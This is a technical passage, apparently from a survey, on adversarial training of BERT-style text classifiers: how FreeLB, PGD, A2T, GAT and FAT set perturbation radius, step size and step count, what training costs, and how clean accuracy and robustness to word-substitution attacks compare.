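min over θ of E [ L(θ, x, y) + α L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ]

where A(θ, x, y) is the text that an attack program produces from x, and α = 1 gives both losses equal weight. The main obstacle is the time that the attack takes. TextFooler needs a separate forward pass to measure the importance of each word. A2T ranks all the words at once by the size of the gradient at each embedding:

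I(xᵢ) = ‖∇ L with respect to eᵢ‖₁

The subscript 1 means that the absolute values of the entries are added up. A2T then replaces words much as TextFooler does, but it looks up synonyms in a stored list and checks the meaning with a small language model that needs a tenth as much memory as TextFooler's.

These changes cut the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 seconds to 5,988. Because each review still takes about six seconds, A2T attacks only enough texts before each epoch to add 20% to the training data. With 20,000 training reviews, this takes at least six and a half hours per epoch at the measured speed. A2T generates all the altered texts with the model as it was at the start of the epoch, so they become outdated as training proceeds, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for every minibatch.

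A2T trains on the kind of change an attacker makes. Yoo and Qi tested BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets with four attacks from other researchers. Training with A2T or a variant of it lowered the attacks' success rates in all but five cases. Two of these attacks choose replacement words differently from A2T, so the protection extends somewhat beyond A2T's own synonym list.

The A2T model was more than 70% accurate on IMDB and Yelp (business reviews) texts that had already fooled an ordinary BERT, but these texts were not generated against the A2T model itself. Some of the benefit may also come from more varied training data. Adding texts that had been translated into German and back often made the models harder to attack too, though it sometimes made them easier to attack on the smallest dataset.

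A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T, takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of a synonym list. Like A2T, it made models harder to attack, but it tended to lower accuracy on clean text, while A2T sometimes raised it. As with BERT-Attack, the replacements can change a text's meaning, and the model then trains on that text with the wrong label.

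## How are the radius, the step size and the number of steps chosen?

The radius ε, the step size α and the step count K together determine how far a perturbation can move a text's embeddings. Researchers usually try several combinations on a development set and keep the one that scores best. In several published combinations, the radius never limits the perturbation.

### FreeLB's settings on GLUE

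Zhu and colleagues list the combination that worked best for each GLUE task. Four of these tasks have not come up before. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, in QQP whether two questions ask the same thing, in STS-B how similar two sentences are, and in WNLI which noun a pronoun refers to. The last three columns of the table follow from the paper's algorithm but do not appear in the paper.

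| Task | ε | α | K | Norm of random start | Combined length of the steps that count | Typical norm at the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| QNLI | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| QQP | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| RTE | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| MRPC | 0.4 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
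| CoLA | 0.2 | 0.025 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| WNLI | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

As before, the random start has a norm of about ε/√3, and only K − 1 steps affect the model. The noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the last column gives the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose legs are the noise and the steps.

On SST-2, the initial noise has a norm of 0.35, and only one step of 0.1 affects the perturbations used for training. Their norm therefore cannot exceed 0.45 and is typically 0.36, far below the radius of 0.6. Projection never acts, and noise makes up about 92% of the perturbation's squared length. The settings for QQP, RTE, MRPC and CoLA also keep perturbations from reaching the radius before the last pass. On the other four tasks, a perturbation could reach it by then only if the steps happened to point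 largely in the same direction as the noise, which is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions. On those tasks, projection typically changes only the final perturbation, which FreeLB discards.

In the published algorithm, ε mostly sets the amount of random noise, while α and K determine how adversarial the training is. Doubling ε on SST-2 would double the noise and leave the adversarial part unchanged. Zhu and colleagues note that the random start can let a perturbation reach ε even when Kα is smaller than ε, but almost every entry of the start would have to be near an end of its range. On SST-2, the start and both steps together come to at most about 0.55.

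These figures assume that ε sets both the random start and the limit, as it does in the printed algorithm. Some implementations set them separately. The InfoBERT experiments, for example, used a radius of 0.2 or 0.3 with a starting magnitude of 0.1 or 0. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, a benchmark of defences, Wang and Lin (2025) used the defaults of TextDefender, the library from the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues: five steps of 0.03, a starting magnitude of 0.05 and a radius of 1. If the start follows FreeLB's formula, the perturbation's norm cannot exceed 0.18, so this radius has no effect either. Anyone reusing the GLUE values can check the launch scripts that Zhu and colleagues released with their code to see whether ε sets the start, the limit or both.

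Zhu and colleagues ran PGD and FreeAT with the same α and K as FreeLB. If they chose these values to suit FreeLB, their GLUE comparison somewhat favours it.

### Larger perturbations and FreeLB++

Li and colleagues trained BERT with PGD and FreeLB at several radii and then attacked each model. They do not name the dataset, but clean accuracies near 95% suggest AG News.

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
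|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| PGD | 1 or no limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| FreeLB | 1 or no limit | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Raising the radius from 0.01 to 1 more than doubled PGD's accuracy under TextFooler and added 15 points to FreeLB's. FreeLB's lead shrank from 8.7 points to 0.6, which is well within the sampling error for 1,000 attacked texts. At a radius of 0.1, PGD was 7.5 points ahead. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB went from 12.1 points ahead to 2.8 points behind. Which method is more accurate under attack therefore depends on the radius. In the same benchmark's main AG News comparison, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.8% for PGD and 31.6% for FreeLB. Both figures are close to those for ε = 0.01, so FreeLB's lead there may be due to a small radius.

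Li and colleagues cite FreeLB as an example of the usual very small radius, 0.01. Zhu and colleagues, who developed FreeLB, chose that value only for WNLI and used radii 15 to 60 times larger for the other eight tasks. Their stability test also uses 0.01, but as a fraction of the norm of the text's embeddings. The rows for ε = 0.01 therefore show FreeLB with a much smaller radius than its developers used on most tasks, which makes the gain from a larger radius look bigger.

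A radius of 1 gives the same results as no limit because every ascent step has length α. Starting from zero, the triangle inequality gives

‖δ(t)‖ ≤ ‖δ(t−1)‖ + α ≤ ‖δ(t−2)‖ + 2α ≤ … ≤ tα

The perturbation's norm can be at most the number of steps times the step size, plus the norm of any random start. If the radius ε is larger than this total, projection never acts, and the step count determines how far the search can go. With TextDefender's default step size of 0.03, ten steps reach at most 0.3 from the start and thirty reach 0.9. At a radius of 0.01, a single step of 0.03 from zero is three times the limit, so projection shortens it to 0.01.

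Li and colleagues call FreeLB without projection FreeLB++, and PGD without projection PGD-K++. They also used many more steps, 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. Their paper prints these numbers as step sizes, but they only make sense as step counts. Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy, 20 points more than FreeLB. The unlimited FreeLB in the table above kept only 45.8%, so if that table is for AG News, that run probably used fewer than 30 steps.

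They also varied the step count from 0 to 50. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD-K++, then fell with more steps. FreeLB++ may need more steps because it averages over the whole path. If all steps point the same way, 30 steps of FreeLB++ train on perturbations with an average length of 14.5α, while 10 steps of PGD-K++ train on a single perturbation of length 10α. The average perturbation sizes therefore differ much less than the step counts.

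Li and colleagues suggest that a short search explores too little of the embedding space to prepare a model for strong attacks, while a long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original text. *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (2025) similarly questions the default of three steps in FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, because taking so few steps keeps perturbations small.

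### Does the ball contain real word changes?

A perturbation whose L2 norm equals the radius ε moves each word's embedding by ε/√n if it is spread equally over n words. An attacker who replaces k words, each with a word at distance d in the embedding space, moves the text by d√k. This attack stays within the radius only if d is at most ε/√k.

The next table applies both formulas, with ε replaced by the largest norm each method can reach. The FreeLB++ figures assume a step size of 0.03 and leave out the small random start. Li and colleagues let attackers change up to 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB. *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit for SST-2 at 15%.

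| Training | Largest norm | Words per text | Equal share per word | Words an attacker may change | Largest distance per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, GLUE settings, SST-2 | 0.45 | 17 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.32 |
| FreeLB, ε = 0.01, AG News | 0.01 | 44 | 0.0015 | 13 | 0.003 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps, AG News | 0.9 | 44 | 0.14 | 13 | 0.25 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps, IMDB | 0.3 | 208 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.07 |

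Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report distances between word embeddings, so their papers don't show whether synonyms are this close in BERT or RoBERTa. Anyone with the model can compute these distances from its embedding matrix. Without them, Zhu and colleagues' claim that their adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text has no direct support.

Indirect evidence suggests that, at the usual radii, most of TextFooler's successful word replacements lie outside the perturbation ball. In the 2,000-step stability test by Zhu and colleagues, the loss of FreeLB's RoBERTa-large model for MRPC rose by a median of only 0.0036 within radii of about 0.4 or less. When Wang and Lin attacked a smaller RoBERTa trained with FreeLB, TextFooler cut its accuracy on MRPC from 87.5% to 6.4%. If most of the successful replacements lay inside the ball, the stability test should have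 found much larger increases in loss. The two models differed in size and training settings, so the comparison is not exact, but the contrast is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

The gains from larger radii are consistent with this explanation, because a larger ball contains more of the real replacements, or at least comes closer to them.

### When do extra steps stop helping?

Zhu, Gu and colleagues, a different group from FreeLB's developers, trained BERT with FreeLB++ at three step counts. They attacked the resulting models with TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, which takes its replacement words from BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

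| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | SST-2, BAE | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 91.2 | 30.7 |
| FreeLB | 93.1 | 42.7 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 91.3 | 34.6 |
| FreeLB++, 10 steps | 93.3 | 41.9 | 46.1 | 44.2 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 93.4 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 42.9 | 92.3 | 49.8 |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 92.0 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 92.3 | 50.2 |

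On IMDB, going from 10 to 30 steps raised accuracy under TextFooler by 10 points, and going to 50 added almost nothing more. On SST-2, extra steps hardly helped. FreeLB++ with 30 steps beat plain FreeLB by 3 points under TextFooler but did slightly worse under the other two attacks. Clean accuracy fell at 50 steps on SST-2 but not on IMDB. The drop was only about 12 of 872 sentences, so it could be chance, but text length could plausibly explain it. A perturbation of a given norm moves each word about 3.4 times as far in a 17-word sentence as in a 201-word review, so short texts should reach the harmful range sooner.

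Zhu, Gu and colleagues explain the harm by the decision boundary, the surface in embedding space where the model's prediction changes. A moderate search brings examples close to the boundary, which makes the model more robust, while a long search carries them far across it. To test this, they trained one model only on texts that a word-substitution attack had altered until a base model misclassified them. The new model learned these texts almost perfectly but scored only about 15% on clean SST-2 sentences. They then restored the last word that the attack had changed in each text, which put the text back on the correct side of the boundary. A model trained on these "friendly" texts scored about 93%.

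Random guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so 15% suggests that the first model had learned the rule almost backwards. All its training texts contained cues that the base model associated with the wrong label, and the first model learned to associate those cues with the right one. FreeLB++ is less likely to cause this reversal because its perturbations come from the current model and change with every batch. The experiment shows that one-sided adversarial data can ruin a classifier, but not why 50 steps are worse than 30.

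Their method, geometry-aware adversarial training (GAT), uses the friendly texts as a second starting point for the gradient search. It works as follows:

1. Run a word-substitution attack once on the training set.
2. Undo the last substitution in each text that fooled the model.
3. In each training step, find an embedding perturbation for the original text and another for its friendly version.
4. Minimise the sum of three losses, on the clean text, the perturbed original and the perturbed friendly text.

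Because the friendly texts are already near the decision boundary, a short search is enough. With one ascent step, GAT kept 45.8% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, about the same as FreeLB++ with 50 steps. On IMDB, it kept 58.3%, compared with 50.2% for FreeLB++. One-step GAT needs about four passes per minibatch instead of 50, plus the initial attack on the training set.

An ablation on SST-2 under TextBugger tested the gradient step and the friendly texts separately. A single gradient step raised accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 39.6%, the friendly texts alone raised it to 44.4%, and both together raised it to 49.0%. Most of the one-step version's gain thus depends on real word substitutions, which train the model on changes like those in the test. Adding 30 steps of FreeLB++ brought GAT to 53.8% under attack and 92.7% on clean text. In the same set-up, texts that had crossed the boundary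 gave 51.5% under attack and 90.9% on clean text.

The step size had less consistent effects. When Zhu, Gu and colleagues raised α from 0.01 to 0.02 in the 30-step version of GAT, accuracy rose under TextFooler but fell under TextBugger and BAE, and clean accuracy dropped slightly. A step size chosen for one attack may not suit another. Wu and colleagues report that CreAT, which also tries to change the encoder's output, depends less on the step size and step count than ordinary adversarial training does.

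### One step and more epochs

If the gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the search, several small steps achieve little more than one large step. Yang, Liu and He (2025) tested this in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* by comparing the signs of the entries in single-step and multi-step perturbations for 1,000 IMDB reviews. More than 90% of the signs matched, both in an ordinary BERT model and in one trained with PGD. About 50% would match if the perturbations were unrelated. If the entries follow a bell curve, 90% agreement corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between the two perturbations.

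They also found that the perturbation of a given text changes slowly during training. From one epoch to the next, 77% to 97% of its signs stayed the same. Their method, FAT (Fast Adversarial Training), uses both observations:

δ₀ = u ⊙ sign(δ′) / √N

δ = δ₀ + ε g / ‖g‖

Here δ′ is the text's perturbation from the previous epoch, N is the number of entries in δ, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. Each entry of u is a random number between 0 and ε₀, and g is the gradient of the loss at δ₀. FAT has no projection, so ε is the length of its single step, not an upper limit.

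Yang and colleagues set ε₀ to 0.05 and ε to 0.2, so the start has a norm of only 0.03, about a seventh of the step. Even so, replacing it with random noise lowered accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 70.8% to 67.3%. On AG News, the old perturbations helped under TextFooler but were slightly worse than noise under BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Their benefit is therefore less certain than that of the single step.

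FAT takes only one step, so it can train for more epochs with the same computation. It needs two backward passes per text in each epoch, while five-step PGD needs six, so ten epochs of five-step PGD take about as long as 30 epochs of FAT. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, with the PGD figures taken from an earlier paper.

| Dataset | PGD, 5 steps, 10 epochs | FAT, 10 epochs | FAT, 30 epochs |
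|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 26.3 | 37.8 | 70.8 |
| AG News | 37.2 | 37.1 | 62.3 |
| QNLI | 28.1 | 29.1 | 48.3 |

After 10 epochs, one step was as good as five on AG News and QNLI and better on IMDB. Training for 30 epochs added 19 to 33 points. Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, where it did slightly better than FAT with a random start and slightly worse than FAT with the old perturbations. Most of FAT's advantage therefore comes from longer training, which also helps PGD. Clean accuracy settles within a few epochs, but stopping then may produce a much less robust model than the same settings could give with more training.

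These accuracies come from attacks with default settings and are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who restricted their attackers more tightly. Yang and colleagues also do not report results for ordinary fine-tuning for 30 epochs, which would show how much of the gain comes from longer training alone.

When FAT's ε was varied from 0.1 to 1, accuracy under TextFooler was highest at 0.2, and clean accuracy hardly changed up to 0.4. Above 0.4 both fell, and the drop was clearest in clean accuracy on QNLI, whose texts are short. Li and colleagues found that a radius of 1 does no harm. The two results are consistent because Li and colleagues' search never reached that limit, while FAT with ε = 1 moves the embeddings by about that much.

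The search can be even shorter. An earlier version of the paper, Yang, Liu and He (2024), *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, describes FAT-I, which computes a new perturbation only every I epochs and reuses the stored one in between. This reduces the average number of backward passes per text from 2 to 1 + 1/I, or 1.2 for I = 5. However, FAT-I needs more storage than plain FAT, which stores only the signs of the perturbations. For the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, at an average length of 268 words, full perturbations would take about 20 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, while the signs fit into less than one gigabyte.

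### What the steps cost in training time

Wang and Lin measured how long each method took to train a RoBERTa model on a single graphics card. The table shows each time as a multiple of ordinary training time. SIQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations.

| Method | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| TAVAT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

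Wang and Lin list five steps for all three methods. With five steps, PGD needs six full passes per minibatch and FreeLB needs five, so PGD should take about 1.2 times as long as FreeLB. It took between 1.9 and 3.3 times as long. Fixed overheads such as loading data cannot explain the gap. On SST-2, FreeLB took 2.6 times as long as ordinary training, not 5 times. Overheads would have to make up 60% of ordinary training time to account for that, and PGD would then take about 3 times as long as ordinary training, but it took 6.3 times as long. On MRPC, PGD took 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, which is also far more than its six passes would explain. The programs probably differ in some other way, such as the number of steps they really run or how efficiently they run them.

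These measurements therefore apply to one set of programs, not to the methods in general. It is safer to plan from the number of passes and then do a short timed run. FreeLB++ with 30 steps needs about 30 passes per minibatch, ten times as many as FreeLB with three. The same compute would allow ten times as many epochs of the three-step version, and FAT's results suggest that using some of it for extra epochs is better than using it all for extra steps.

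### A tuning procedure

No published study varies ε, α, K, the size of the random start and the number of epochs together. The evidence above nevertheless suggests a reasonable order for tuning them:

1. Decide whether the aim is clean accuracy or robustness. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, clean accuracy was best at 5 steps and robustness at 10 to 30.
2. Measure how far apart words and their likely replacements are in the model's own embedding space. If a typical distance is d and an attacker may change k words, d√k is the norm that a perturbation needs to reach that far. Training at that size may harm clean accuracy, so use it as a reference point and not as a target.
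3. Set the random start separately from the radius and keep it small, for example at 0.05.
4. Begin with one to three steps and vary their combined length, Kα, between about 0.1 and 0.4. Set ε above the combined length and the start together, so that only one setting controls the size. Try smaller values first for short texts.
5. Train until accuracy under attack stops rising, even if clean accuracy settled much earlier.
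6. Only then increase K, and compare the result with a run that spends the same computation on more epochs.
7. Choose the final settings on development texts with at least two kinds of attack and several random seeds. With 1,000 attacked texts, a difference of two points between two models can easily be chance.

Two control runs make the results easier to interpret. One uses random noise of the same norm as the adversarial perturbation, with no ascent steps, to show whether the gradient contributes anything. The other is ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of epochs.

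Logging the perturbation's norm and the loss after each step makes most bad settings visible during training.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss after the last step is barely higher than at the random start | The steps are too short | Raise α, not ε |
| Projection shortens the perturbation after every step | The steps are too long for the radius | Raise ε or lower α |
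| Changing ε makes no difference | The perturbation never reaches the radius | Tune Kα instead |
| The model gets most perturbed training texts wrong and clean accuracy falls | The perturbations are too large for the length of the texts | Lower α or K |
| The embeddings grow during training | The model is weakening a perturbation of fixed size | Normalise the embeddings, or set ε as a fraction of their norm |
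| Accuracy under attack is still rising in the last epoch | Training is too short | Add epochs before adding steps |
| Accuracy rises under one attack and falls under another | The settings suit one kind of word change | Choose settings by the weakest result |

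## Does adversarial training cost accuracy on unaltered text?

Image classifiers usually become less accurate on unaltered pictures after adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet, but they report gains for text. Later studies of BERT and related models mostly find that small embedding perturbations rarely reduce accuracy on unaltered text. However, many of the reported gains are too small to distinguish from chance, and accuracy does fall for some models and tasks.

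Part of the contrast comes from how researchers choose their settings. In vision, they usually want a robust classifier and make the perturbations strong enough to get one. Zhu and colleagues wanted higher clean accuracy and tuned their settings for it on each task. Such tuning can select very weak perturbations, so accuracy will rarely end up far below that of ordinary fine-tuning. *Robust Alignment* (2026) continues the work on reconciling clean accuracy with robustness.

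### FreeLB's results on GLUE

On the GLUE test server, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated how large an accuracy gain must be to be reliably detected on each GLUE test set. The last column of the table gives the gain that a standard significance test would detect four times out of five.

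| Task | Training examples | BERT-base | With FreeLB | Change | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 66.4 | 70.1 | +3.7 | 1.2 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 8,500 | 52.1 | 54.5 | +2.4 | – |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 90.5 | 91.8 | +1.3 | 0.6 |
| MNLI, matched | 393,000 | 84.6 | 85.7 | +1.1 | 0.7 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 364,000 | 89.2 | 89.6 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.5 | 93.6 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
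| WNLI | 634 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 0 | 5.3 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 3,700 | 84.8 | 83.5 | −1.3 | 1.6 |

RTE and CoLA, which have little training data, account for about two thirds of the rise in the overall score. The gains on RTE, QNLI, MNLI and QQP exceed the thresholds, while the changes on SST-2 and MRPC do not. The thresholds apply to models close to the best of May 2020 and would be higher for BERT-base, because weaker models agree with each other on fewer examples.

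These thresholds allow only for chance in the choice of test texts, and chance in training can matter more. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of three small GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds that set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. The best runs scored 77.3 on RTE and 67.6 on CoLA, compared with published scores of 70.4 and 60.6. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, partly because some runs failed outright. A gain of 3.7 points on RTE from one submission could therefore be luck. The comparison also mixes two implementations, since the BERT-base scores come from BERT's developers.

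Random seeds matter much less on large datasets. On SST-2, Dodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across seeds. The gain on MNLI is therefore more credible, and Wu and colleagues reproduced it. Over five runs, FreeLB raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 85.5%.

RoBERTa-large's overall score on the test server rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues obtained the higher figure with an ensemble of seven models per task, so the increase does not show how much a single model gains. Their development results are more informative because they come from five runs with different seeds. The table gives medians, with standard deviations in brackets.

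| Task | Development examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | Gain | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.79 (0.2) | 0.23 | 2 |
| MRPC | 408 | 90.69 (0.5) | 91.42 (0.7) | 0.73 | 3 |
| RTE | 277 | 85.61 (1.7) | 88.13 (1.2) | 2.52 | 7 |
| CoLA | 1,043 | 67.57 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) | 3.55 | – |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.67 (0.08) | 0.47 | – |

With five runs per method, the gains on CoLA and STS-B are about four times their standard error, and the gain on RTE is about twice its standard error. The gains on MRPC and SST-2 are less than twice their standard error. The SST-2 gain amounts to two more sentences classified correctly, which is within the spread between runs. On MNLI, QNLI and QQP, Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with published RoBERTa scores instead of running RoBERTa themselves, and found gains of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

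The development gains may also overstate FreeLB's benefit, because it had three extra settings to tune. On the test server, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by only 0.2 on CoLA and 0.5 on RTE. Those scores came from ensembles, which may hide some of what a single model would gain. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the FreeLB model with the best development accuracy (78.81%) scored 71.84% on the test set, slightly below plain RoBERTa's 72.1%.

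Better fine-tuning without perturbations can match some of the gains from adversarial training. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large this way, training for longer and correcting the optimiser. Their median scores over ten runs were slightly higher than FreeLB's on MNLI (90.8 against 90.6) and SST-2 (96.9 against 96.8), but lower on RTE (87.4 against 88.1) and CoLA (68.4 against 71.1). The results come from different laboratories, but they suggest that FreeLB's advantage on the tasks with more training data depends on comparing it with a weak baseline.

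The median score was higher with FreeLB on all eight development sets for both RoBERTa and ALBERT-xxlarge, but the size of the gain varied. ALBERT's gains ranged from 0.1 points on MNLI and SST-2 to 1.7 on CoLA. Gains on all eight tasks would be unlikely if FreeLB had no effect, although tuning on these same development sets favours it on every task.

Larger test sets give firmer evidence. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 93.0% with FreeLB and 93.2% with PGD. On 25,000 reviews, FreeLB made about 225 fewer mistakes than ordinary fine-tuning and PGD about 275 fewer, which is too many to be explained by the choice of reviews.

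### Why might text differ from images?

Wu and colleagues note that researchers have not settled what causes the gain in clean accuracy. One possibility is that text researchers use weak perturbations, although this can explain only why accuracy doesn't fall, not why it rises. In the step-count sweep by Li and colleagues, clean accuracy peaked at five steps and then fell, as this explanation predicts. But FreeLB++ with 30 steps still had 95.1% clean accuracy on AG News, against 94.5% for plain BERT, while more than doubling accuracy under TextFooler.

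Another possibility is that any small disturbance discourages a model from memorising its training data. If so, the benefit should be largest when there is little data, and random noise should work as well as a gradient search. The GLUE results only partly fit this explanation. RTE and CoLA gained the most, but MRPC, which is also small, gained little or lost, and BERT-base gained more than a point on MNLI, the task with the most training data.

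Random noise did as well as a gradient search on most GLUE tasks when the perturbations were tiny, but with larger ones only the search helped on MNLI. Regularisation by noise may therefore explain some of the small gains, but not the gain on MNLI.

A third explanation is that a slightly shifted word embedding does not correspond to any word. Training can therefore smooth the model's response to such embeddings with less risk of erasing distinctions between real words. In contrast, a slightly altered photograph is still a possible photograph, so a classifier that learns to ignore the alteration may also lose detail it needs for real photographs.

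Measured distances support the premise. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports how far each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, is from its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any single number of the vector. The median distance is 0.106, and the closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart. SMART's limit of 0.00001 per number is 3,000 times smaller than the distance between that closest pair. The comparison is less direct for FreeLB, because its radius limits the combined change to all the numbers. *SemRoDe* (2024) gives 0.5 as the usual size of a training perturbation and notes that a real word substitution shifts an embedding by much more.

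If embedding perturbations preserve clean accuracy because they fall in the empty space between words, training on real substitutions should reduce it more. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training using BERT models trained on film reviews from IMDB or MR. They also tested each model on Yelp business reviews. Their PGD used three steps and a radius of 0.003, and its training loss included the unaltered text. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

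| Training | IMDB | Yelp, after training on IMDB | MR | Yelp, after training on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 |
| PGD | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 |
| Perturbations with a label-free penalty | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 |
| Word substitutions from A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 |
| Word substitutions from BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 |

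PGD improved all four scores, and both kinds of word substitution lowered all four. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to substitutions that change a text's meaning but keep its label. Their experiment does not separate this effect from that of using actual words instead of points between them in the embedding space.

Perturbations can be useful even when they point towards real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts them to directions from one word towards others and reports that task performance is maintained. A small step in such a direction still ends between words, so this result is compatible with the empty-space explanation but does not confirm it.

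Mao, Chen and colleagues suspected that adversarial training helps with text because text consists of discrete symbols. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022), they tested this idea on images by converting each picture into a sequence of "visual words" from a fixed vocabulary and training on adversarial changes to these symbols. Image classification and object detection both improved. This supports a role for discrete inputs, but the closest equivalent for text, training on word substitutions, lowered accuracy in the film review experiments. This may be because replacing a real word can reverse the meaning of a review, whereas replacing a visual word seldom changes what a picture shows.

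Altinisik and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the network's neurons. They trained BERT to label parts of speech, picked the neurons most strongly associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated them had that label. For the eight labels they list, 66% of the words matched after PGD and 46% after ordinary training. They conclude that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons. For past-tense verbs, however, all five words matched after ordinary training and none did after PGD. The models they analysed also learned a different task from the sentiment models whose accuracy had improved.

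### Where clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy when the search is very long, as FreeLB++ with 50 steps did on SST-2, but also at ordinary step counts. In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin trained four encoder models with the same five-step settings. The newest and largest, BGE-M3, was built to produce text embeddings for search. The table shows the change in clean accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points.

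| Model | Method | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PGD | +1.10 | +0.38 | −0.34 | +0.29 |
| BERT | FreeLB | +0.44 | +0.75 | +1.05 | +0.80 |
| RoBERTa | PGD | +0.50 | −0.75 | +0.52 | −0.51 |
| RoBERTa | FreeLB | +1.32 | +0.47 | +0.58 | +0.19 |
| DeBERTa | PGD | −0.55 | −1.50 | −0.11 | −1.17 |
| DeBERTa | FreeLB | 0.00 | +0.47 | −1.51 | +0.14 |
| BGE-M3 | PGD | −0.50 | +0.56 | −0.41 | +0.43 |
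| BGE-M3 | FreeLB | +0.49 | +1.12 | −0.29 | +0.24 |

PGD lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on all four datasets, with drops from 95.22% to 94.67% on SST-2 and from 90.71% to 89.21% on MR. Across the four test sets, DeBERTa gave 53 fewer correct answers out of 6,738. If the versions trained with and without PGD disagreed on 6% of the texts, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20 correct answers, so the choice of test texts probably doesn't explain the overall loss. Random variation between training runs still could, and Wang and Lin can't rule it out because they report one figure per setting and no spread.

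On MR and SciTail, PGD also lowered DeBERTa's accuracy under both attacks, so the loss on unaltered text did not come with a gain in robustness. The shared settings may have suited DeBERTa badly. FreeLB, which gives less weight to the strongest perturbations, lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text only on MRPC, and TAVAT raised it on all four datasets.

Strong models do not always lose accuracy from adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that models for other tasks, searching and ranking text, can also become more robust without becoming less effective.

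The loss in accuracy can also be limited to unfamiliar text. In the film review experiments, the label-free penalty raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MR but lowered it by 5.3 points on Yelp. Testing only on text from the same source as the training data would have shown the gain but not the loss.

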